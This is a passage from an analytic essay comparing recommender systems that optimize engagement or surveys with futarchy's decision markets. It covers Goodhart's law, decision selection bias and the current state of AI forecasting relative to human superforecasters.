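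Meta tested the model on more than 10 million users. Favourable survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, unfavourable ones fell by 6.84 per cent, total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent, and retention improved. Khambatta and colleagues' participants clicked less when the target was better, so the two results differ on whether a platform loses engagement by making the change. One reason may be that Meta added the survey score to its existing formula as a modest boost or penalty, and also used it to find more candidate videos, while Khambatta and colleagues replaced one target with the other.

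The rise in survey ratings isn't independent evidence of welfare, because Meta trained the model to predict answers to this kind of question. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' answers has a more severe form of the same problem. People can also be interested in videos that don't benefit them. For example, a gambler trying to stop could truthfully give a betting video five out of five. A separate question, such as whether people regretted the evening's viewing, would have been more informative.

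Survey answers are also scarce. Meta collects thousands a day from an audience many times larger, and its engineers list sampling bias and poor service to people with little history as unsolved problems. The model must predict everyone else's answers from their behaviour, so its predictions will be least accurate for people who engage with things for unusual reasons.

WIRED describes an experiment that may provide more evidence. Outside researchers work with Meta staff on a Facebook feed that responds to people's feedback over several months. Only users who agree to take part get this feed.

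### Separating value from temptation

Surveys treat what people say as the target. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume instead that both ratings and choices are mixtures. Each item has an enrichment u, which is what the user gets from it, and a temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. When choosing, the user picks the option with the highest score:

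choice score = λ × u + (1 − λ) × v

Ratings follow the same rule with a different λ, the weight on enrichment. The main assumption is that λ is larger for ratings than for choices, because people reflect more when they judge a film than when they pick one. Ratings can still partly reflect temptation. Suppose λ is 0.3 for choices and 0.7 for ratings. A film with an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 6 then scores 5.7 when people choose and 5.3 when they rate. A platform that knew both scores and both weights could solve the two equations to recover the 5 and the 6. In practice, it must estimate all of these values from data.

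Even with the estimates, the platform shouldn't simply recommend the most enriching item, because the user may not consume it. Users are enriched only by what they end up consuming, and that depends on what else they could be doing. For example, one of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, sent it back unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight.

An example with invented numbers shows how much. The weight is still 0.3, and a platform can recommend the series, a documentary (enrichment 9, temptation 2), or nothing. The table gives the enrichment the user ends up with.

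| What else the user could do | Documentary | Series | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll another app (enrichment 1, temptation 6.5) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Sit on a long flight (0, 0) | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Revise for an exam (10, 1) | 9 | 5 | 10 |

When the user has another app at hand, the series is the best recommendation, because the user would ignore the documentary and scroll instead. On the flight, the best recommendation is the documentary, and before an exam, it is best to recommend nothing. A platform that knew only how enriching each item is would get two of these three cases wrong, while one that maximized its own use would always recommend something, even before the exam.

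Anwar and colleagues prove that the platform's best strategy is to choose, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user rejects it. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except the user's current alternative. Knowing exactly how tempting an item is helps here, because the platform uses temptation to predict what people will do and doesn't reward it for its own sake.

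In tests on simulated users and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, the method did better than recommending by revealed preferences or by enrichment alone. But MovieLens doesn't measure enrichment, so the result there depends on the model's assumptions about what ratings mean. The method also suits films better than short posts, because people decide whether to start a film but have read a short post on X or Facebook almost as soon as it appears.

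### Using return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, use a signal that needs no survey, which is when people come back. Their idea is that a session of moreish content draws a user back within hours or not at all, while a useful one makes them more likely to return for weeks. They model the rate of visits as

visit rate = base rate + sum over past sessions of (impulse effect + utility effect)

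where the impulse effect of each session fades faster than the utility effect.

Suppose a moreish session and a useful session each lead to 0.3 extra visits on average, with a typical delay of half a day for the moreish session and ten days for the useful one. A platform that only counts visits would rate the sessions equally. But about half of the extra visits from the useful session come more than a week later, and practically none of those from the moreish one do. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate the two effects. The platform can then rank items by estimated utility alone.

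Such a model could detect problems that a simple retention target misses. After Facebook adopted MSI, daily use mostly improved while people reported worse feeds, and the model might have traced some of those visits to impulse. So far, Agarwal and colleagues have tested it only on synthetic data that followed their own assumptions. They also leave out long-term addiction, in which people keep coming back regardless of how their last visits went. In the model, a habit that lasts for months could look exactly like utility, as could the need to keep up with friends who make all their plans on the platform.

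### Leaving it to users to steer

If the platform won't change its target, users could try to change what it learns from their behaviour. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would require. As in the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to start an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm maximizes total engagement and knows how users of each type behave.

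Suppose that tempting videos hold a user for 20 minutes each and rewarding ones for 5. The algorithm will recommend the tempting ones unless the user opens fewer than one in four of them, because at one in four both kinds yield 5 minutes per recommendation. To get better recommendations later, the user must therefore turn down most of the tempting videos, including some they would have somewhat enjoyed. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and everyone else ends up following the algorithm's goal.

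This becomes much easier if users can press a button that takes a little effort and brings them no direct benefit, because they can then reveal their dislike without refusing so many videos. X's "not interested" option looks like such a button. But users in the model still need some foresight and must know what the algorithm learns from their clicks. Real users who open an app to avoid thinking may lack both.

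### Better knowledge of a better target

None of the tests on real people so far varied accuracy while keeping a good target fixed. A simulation by Uğurel and Yabe comes closest. Over 60 days, 250 simulated people in a city choose where to spend their evenings, and a recommender suggests restaurants, parks or concerts. A trip's utility is the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there. The simulation can also run the same evening without recommendations.

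The standard recommender ranks places by signals such as popularity, proximity and past likes. A second version uses the same ranking but leaves out any place whose utility, by the system's uncertain estimates, is too far below that of the best available option. A third version has access to each person's exact preferences and ranks places by utility.

| | Mean utility | Worse off than without recommendations | Better off |
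|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Filtered by estimated regret | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The fall from 39.7 to 27.8 per cent reflects both a change of target and a gain in accuracy. The filtered version helps separate the two because it takes account of utility but relies on estimates of it. By that comparison, the change of target accounts for about 70 per cent of the fall in the share of people harmed and just over half of the rise in mean utility. Greater accuracy accounts for most of the rest, though the third version also uses utility to rank places, not only to filter them.

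When the recommender was designed to benefit people, better knowledge of their preferences made its recommendations better for them. This result is partly built in, because the simulation can look up its artificial people's exact utilities, whereas no platform can look up what a video was worth to someone. Even with perfect knowledge of preferences, more than a quarter of people would have had a better evening without the recommendation. Uğurel and Yabe explain that the recommender doesn't account for traffic congestion or where people would have gone on their own.

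## How far the evidence carries over to decision markets

Under futarchy, elected representatives would choose the target, as a platform's engineers do for a feed, and traders would supply the predictions. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007) describes how the target and the predictions would combine to make laws.

### How prices would make laws

The representatives' main job would be to define the welfare metric and oversee the agencies that later measure it. Hanson's simplest version takes the square root of GDP in each future year and averages the results, counting each year a few per cent less than the one before. A slightly more complex version takes the square root separately for each group of citizens, which gives more weight to gains for poorer groups. Raising one group's income from 100 to 121 then counts as much as raising a richer group's from 400 to 441,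 because both increase the square root by 1.

A sponsor can then propose a policy, perhaps for a fee. Two markets open in an asset that pays according to the metric, which Hanson scales to lie between 0 and 1. Trades in the first market count only if the proposal becomes law, and trades in the second only if it doesn't. Suppose the asset pays one dollar times the metric's final value, and a trader buys it in the first market for 62 cents. If the proposal passes and the metric ends up at 0.66, the trader gains 4 cents. If the proposal fails, the trader gets the 62 cents back. The trader therefore needs to consider only how the country would do if the proposal passed, and the market price is the traders' joint forecast for that case.

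If the first price is clearly above the second, the proposal becomes law. Hanson suggests one possible test of "clearly", which is that the gap should be, on average, at least twice the difference between the best offers to buy and to sell in each of two consecutive weeks. When only one of several proposals can be adopted, the natural extension is to choose the one with the highest price.

People who sponsor proposals in a decision market correspond to people who post to a feed, since both want the system to pick what they have written.

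### Two policies and two levels of accuracy

Suppose a government must choose between two policies. Policy A pays for more clinics. It raises the metric by 2 and welfare by 3, because it also spares people pain that the metric doesn't measure. Policy B gives tax breaks for very long working hours. It raises the metric by 3 through higher output but lowers welfare by 4, because people lose sleep and time with their children.

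If prices were exact, B would always win. If each price has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, the error in the gap between the two prices has a standard deviation of 2.83. B, whose true lead is 1, then wins 64 per cent of the time, and expected welfare is −1.5. If better traders cut the standard deviation of each price's error to 0.5, B wins 92 per cent of the time and expected welfare falls to −3.4. But if B raised welfare by 4 instead of lowering it, the same improvement in accuracy would raise expected welfare from 3.6 to 3.9.

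The effect of accuracy also depends on what else is on offer and on how the government uses the prices.

| | Expected welfare, price error 2 | Expected welfare, price error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, B harmful | −1.5 | −3.4 |
| A against B, B beneficial | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Nine policies like A against one harmful B | 1.6 | −1.7 |
| A and harmful B each judged against no change | −1.1 | −1.0 |

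In the third row, one of the ten policies is harmful. The market picks it 67 per cent of the time when prices are accurate but only 20 per cent when they are noisy, because errors usually raise the price of one of the nine good policies above that of the harmful one. Noise thus gives the most protection when harmful policies with high scores are rare.

In the last row, the policies don't exclude each other, and the government adopts any policy if the metric's price is higher with that policy than without it. This is closer to Hanson's basic rule, and accuracy now helps slightly. B should never pass, but its effect on the metric is so large that the government adopts it 86 per cent of the time even when prices are noisy. Most of the damage therefore occurs without accurate prices. More accurate prices raise B's chance of approval to nearly 100 per cent, but they also raise A's from 76 per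 cent to nearly 100.

### Proposals and their sponsors

A feed picks a few posts from a large pool many times a day, while a national government makes far fewer decisions. In Hanson's plan for a central bank, the choice each week is only whether to raise interest rates, lower them or leave them alone. With only three options, none is likely to score very well on the metric while doing great harm in some other way.

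But Hanson would also use futarchy for decisions too small to visibly change a national metric. A general law could, for example, require a city to build any stadium that traders expect to raise regional welfare, or just to make a profit. Such local markets would have more proposals and narrower metrics than the national one, so the evidence from feeds probably applies more closely to them.

Laws also accumulate, whereas a feed shows new posts at every visit. A government that keeps adopting whatever raises the metric resembles the step-by-step optimizer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which drives every feature the metric omits to its lowest level. A government would reach that point only if someone kept finding policies that raise the metric at the expense of what it omits.

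Sponsors would have a reason to look for them. In one of Hanson's examples, a sponsor pays $100,000 to submit a proposal and receives $1 million from the government if it passes. The sponsor breaks even with a 10 per cent chance of approval, not counting the cost of writing the proposal. Because the reward depends on the forecast of the metric, sponsors have the same kind of incentive as people who make clickbait.

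More accurate prices would weaken this incentive for empty proposals, which do nothing, but strengthen it for both useful proposals and ones that exploit the metric. Suppose a proposal needs a price lead of 1 to pass. If the error in each price falls from 2 to 0.5, an empty proposal's chance of passing falls from 36 per cent to 8 per cent, which makes it unprofitable to sponsor. The chance of approval for a policy like B rises from 76 per cent to nearly 100.

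Feeds offer some evidence on how people respond to such rewards. When Facebook began to reward comments and reshares, publishers and political parties shifted towards outrage. The feed experiments mostly don't measure this response, so they would be a poor guide to how much sponsors might exploit a national metric.

### Who chooses the metric, and who bears the result

A company has a commercial interest in engagement, while voters have no reason to choose a metric they know is bad for them. The smart pantry showed that good intentions aren't enough, but it fails because it learns from impulsive behaviour. National metrics depend much less on impulse. An angry reaction to a policy, for example, doesn't raise GDP. GDP also consists largely of things people pay for, so the studies of online shops, where better prediction seemed to help, may be a better guide than the studies of feeds. But GDP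 still counts purchases people regret and leaves out unpaid care.

The long horizon of Hanson's metric removes another source of harm. Knight's short-sighted curator overplays a listener's favourites because it ignores how today's song affects next year's enjoyment. If a metric counts each year 3 per cent less than the one before, more than half its weight falls after the first twenty years. A policy that pleases people now but exhausts them later would score badly, provided traders could foresee the exhaustion.

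However, a long horizon also makes feedback slow. A platform learns within seconds whether a user has clicked, and Facebook had survey evidence of worse feeds within months of changing its target. A government that adopted policy B might wait years to find out how it had affected people's sleep and family life, and even then it would have no otherwise identical country without the policy for comparison.

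A feed can also show each user different posts, while a law generally applies to everyone. On the Indian app TipTop, the personalized model showed fewer toxic posts to people who didn't engage with them. Accurate prices for a national metric would not similarly protect a minority that a policy harms. Citizens also can't easily leave. In the model of a user with two selves, people quit once they expect no benefit from a visit, which limits the average harm. Citizens would have to emigrate or persuade others to change the metric.

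### Thresholds, courts and vetoes

Requiring a clear lead in price is a poor safeguard because it mainly excludes policies with small effects on the metric. If the price error is 0.5 and a proposal must lead by 2.5, policy A, the good one, passes only 24 per cent of the time, while policy B, the bad one, passes 76 per cent of the time.

Under one of Hanson's two other protections, the constitution could let courts reject policies that violate stated rights, whatever the market prices. Such a veto avoids a weakness in Facebook's practice of halving the scores of bad posts, which failed when the scores were enormous. But the veto covers only harms that someone has written down in advance.

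The other protection is a second market that forecasts the metric as representatives will define it later, for instance in a year. If traders expect a policy to lower that future metric, the policy is rejected. People who spot a flaw in the metric can therefore profit by betting that the representatives will agree and correct it.

In the example, suppose that representatives who recognised B's harm would rewrite the metric to match welfare exactly. B's effect would then be −4 under the new metric, compared with +3 under the old one. Traders would veto B if they put the chance of this correction above 43 per cent, because the expected effect would then be negative. Forecasting the representatives' decisions more accurately helps here, and the veto can come before the harm happens. But the veto doesn't prevent harms that representatives will still not recognise a year later.

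Both protections require someone to notice the harm. They also work only if policies can't change the measurements. Hanson would therefore bar markets from approving any proposal that substantially alters how the agencies measure welfare. He would also have several agencies collect similar data, and would use the median of their estimates.

### The Goodhart objection and Hanson's replies

Many critics expect Goodhart's law to make futarchy fail even with these protections. One of them, Sunil Suri, warns that people would pursue the chosen number regardless of the harm to anything else, and cause failures that nobody anticipates. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson replies that every system has some measure that determines who and what wins, and that in a democracy this measure is votes, which politicians already game.

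This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that governments today have no proxy. It doesn't answer the accuracy claim, because a government might do less harm by pursuing a poor measure clumsily than by pursuing a somewhat better one precisely. Votes also differ from an official metric because voters can punish a government for any harm, including one that nobody thought to measure.

Hanson argues in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that futarchy risks slightly more error about values in return for much less error about consequences. The formula from the previous section shows when this trade is worth making. If errors are random, the benefit is proportional to the correlation between predictions and the target, multiplied by the correlation between the target and welfare. Nobody has measured these correlations for a real government, but suppose they are 0.3 and 0.7 for present-day politics,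 which gives a product of 0.21. A futarchy with correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 would do better, with a product of 0.30. If its target had a correlation of only 0.3 with welfare, the product would be 0.18 and it would do worse. If that correlation were negative, more accurate predictions would do more harm.

Hanson's more practical reply is that the metric needn't be crude. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, he suggests adding happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment to GDP. In the two-policy example, the original metric misses 1 unit of A's benefit and 7 units of B's harm. Capturing more than an eighth of these missing effects would be enough to rank A above B. A metric that captured a quarter of them would score A at 2.25 and B at 1.25. Reducing the price error from 2 to 0.5 would then raise expected welfare from 0.5 to 2.4, instead of lowering it as it does with the original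 metric.

Some of those effects are hard to measure, and critics fear that an official metric would leave them out. Economists have a well-known argument that paying teachers only for test scores leads them to neglect everything else, so a flat salary can be better. Hanson argues that this doesn't apply to speculators, because they care little about risk and only make forecasts, whereas teachers dislike risky pay and can quietly choose where to put effort. A futarchy could therefore include very noisy measures, such as the median ranking of a city centre's beauty by several independent commissions.

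Hanson is right that random errors in a measurement do little harm in decision markets, because traders who can't predict them will ignore them. Errors that a policy can push in one direction are more harmful. For example, a city could learn what the commissioners like and build only that. In this case, the sponsors and the officials who carry out policy might behave like the teachers, though the traders don't. He concedes that a crude metric does more harm the more easily policies can shift its errors, but argues that businesses have the same problem with managers' pay and often keep it under control.

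Each part of a broad metric also affects decisions only to the extent that traders can forecast it. If they can predict a policy's effect on next year's output but not on health in twenty years, the prices of rival policies will differ mainly because of output, even if health makes up half the metric. As in the selection formula, the effect of better forecasting depends on which part forecasters learn to predict. If traders got better at forecasting output first, the damage could increase for a time, and later progress in forecasting health could reverse it.

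Hanson expects representatives to improve the metric step by step, starting with something like GDP. Anyone who wanted a change would point to real or imagined choices that the current metric gets wrong. Peter McCluskey, who commented on drafts of Hanson's paper, suggested a variant in which representatives or juries judge a random sample of such choices, and speculators bet on which candidate metric will agree most with those judgements. This resembles how platforms train models on survey answers, and it has the same weakness, which is that the judges may not know what is good for people.

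The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed "predictocracy", in which markets forecast whether later evaluators will approve of a decision, so nobody has to write a formula for welfare. This is closer to asking viewers afterwards whether an evening was well spent than to counting the hours they watched. The evaluators could consider harms nobody foresaw, but a decision's sponsors would have a reason to please them.

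The strongest argument for futarchy may be that governments already rely on crude numbers. Hanson points out that economists recommend policies because studies link them to higher GDP, and argues that anyone who accepts such advice should also accept a market's forecast of GDP. This holds if the forecast replaces the study as one piece of advice among several. It is less convincing if the policy with the best forecast automatically becomes law, because a minister who reads a study can still reject a policy that would obviously make people miserable.

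### When an accurate forecast gives the wrong advice

A decision market can mislead even when its metric matches welfare perfectly. Suppose an emergency health budget raises the metric by 1, while an epidemic lowers it by 5. Officials see private reports from hospitals and approve the budget mostly when they expect an epidemic. An epidemic occurs in 80 per cent of the cases where they approve it and 20 per cent of the cases where they don't. On average, the metric changes by −3 with the budget and by −1 without it. If traders price both cases correctly, the budget will appear to lower the metric by 2, although it always raises it by 1.

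The markets forecast what happens if officials approve the budget, and approval is a sign of bad news. Forecasting the metric more accurately in each case would not remove this problem, which is distinct from proxy damage. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson traces it to decisions that use different information from what the prices contain. His example is a market on whether a company should dismiss its chief executive. If the board knows more than the traders, the prices can favour keeping the chief executive even when the traders' own information favours dismissal. Hanson designed this example as a worst case, and found the problem rare across the other patterns of correlation he tried.

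The blogger Dynomight considers the problem much more serious. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* starts from a similar market on whether Tesla should fire Elon Musk. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, discusses an experiment that Bolton Bailey ran on one of Dynomight's examples. Traders bet on two coins. Coin A landed heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B had a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always landed heads, and otherwise it always landed tails. A day before the markets closed, traders would learn whether coin B always landed heads or always landed tails. The organiser would then flip whichever coin had the higher price at closing and cancel all bets on the other.

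If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and the bets on it wouldn't count. Bets on B therefore counted almost only if B was certain to land heads, so traders bid its price far above A's, even though A was the better choice given what they knew. The prices were correct after the announcement.

Dynomight then described a version in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that traders learn the truth about coin B. Until either happens, a rational trader would pay about 74 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if B lands heads, because some bets that would have lost are cancelled instead. If the markets closed before traders learned the truth, the organiser would flip B because of its higher price, even if A landed heads 70 per cent of the time.

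Hanson agrees that such prices are badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. He would let the market decide directly, or let insiders trade so that prices reflect what they know, and announce the moment of decision shortly beforehand. In Dynomight's second version, he would hold a market before each possible closing, with "wait" as a third option.

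These remedies would reduce the bias but conflict with another part of his design. His sample rule averages prices over two weeks to make sure that a price lead is real. Traders in the first week therefore trade before second-week news that can change the decision, which is the sequence he wants to avoid. A shorter period would reduce that problem but let brief pricing errors decide more laws.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also proposes randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the policies that the markets would otherwise approve. This should show what happens when a policy is rejected for reasons unrelated to the state of the country. A reader asked whether the bets would have to depend on the random draw itself, and it seems that they often would. If a proposal has an even chance of winning in the market, random rejections make up only about 5 per cent of its failures, so the price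 for "not adopted" mostly reflects ordinary failures. Random rejections make up about half of the failures if the proposal has a 95 per cent chance of winning.

Platforms have a related problem, because they train their models on how users responded to posts selected by an earlier ranking. But a platform can show different posts to millions of randomly chosen users, as TipTop did, and measure the effects within weeks. A government that rejected good policies at random would do more harm with each experiment and could run far fewer of them.

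### How much AI traders would sharpen prices

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because its business is human forecasting, but the institute also acknowledges this limitation.

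Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems with people forecasting at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point difference is well within what chance could produce. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the site's summer tournament.

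But AI that forecasts as well as skilled people doesn't necessarily improve a market price. Some ForecastBench questions come from existing prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current price. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, reliably beat the price they were given. AI traders might therefore add little to the price in a busy market. They could matter more in a market on an obscure policy that few people would study. Wilson's results also suggest that adding more bots won't help by itself, since a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the professionals than the ten best did. A market might handle weak bots better than a simple average would, because bad traders lose money and, with it, influence over the price.

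Futarchy needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each policy, and AI systems have been weaker at these. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems available about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expected gradual improvement.

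The causal question of what a policy would change is even harder. An AI system could forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. To test such forecasts, the institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. If AI systems become good at these forecasts, they could advise a government directly on effects that traders in a decision market can only bet on conditionally.

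Scores on ordinary questions may also overstate how much AI would change decisions. Suppose each price in the two-policy example has an error of 2, mostly from uncertainty about the world economy that affects both prices equally. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, B already wins 87 per cent of the time. AI traders who removed all the shared uncertainty would cut the error in each price to 0.63, but B would still win 87 per cent of the time. Only better forecasts of the difference between the policies would change the choice, for better or worse.

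If more accurate prices were dangerous, a government couldn't easily make them less accurate by allowing careless trading. Hanson argues that random trades attract informed traders, who profit by trading against them, and that prices then tend to become more accurate. To weaken the markets' effect, a government would have to restrict who can bet or add randomness to the decisions themselves.

### Decision markets already in use

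Nobody has yet governed a country by futarchy. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, a report from the crypto investment firm Galaxy, counted 22 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) that used decision markets in October 2026 to govern a total of $50.5 million, an average of about $2.3 million each. DAOs are online groups that hold money in common and follow rules written in software.

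Their experience can show whether traders turn up, whether someone can buy a decision and how often selection distorts prices. It is less informative about Goodhart's law. Such markets typically forecast the price of the organisation's own token, a digital asset that its members hold partly as an investment. A higher price is much of what those members want, so the gap between metric and goal is smaller than for a nation that voted to maximize GDP. A member who dislikes a decision can also sell the token and leave.
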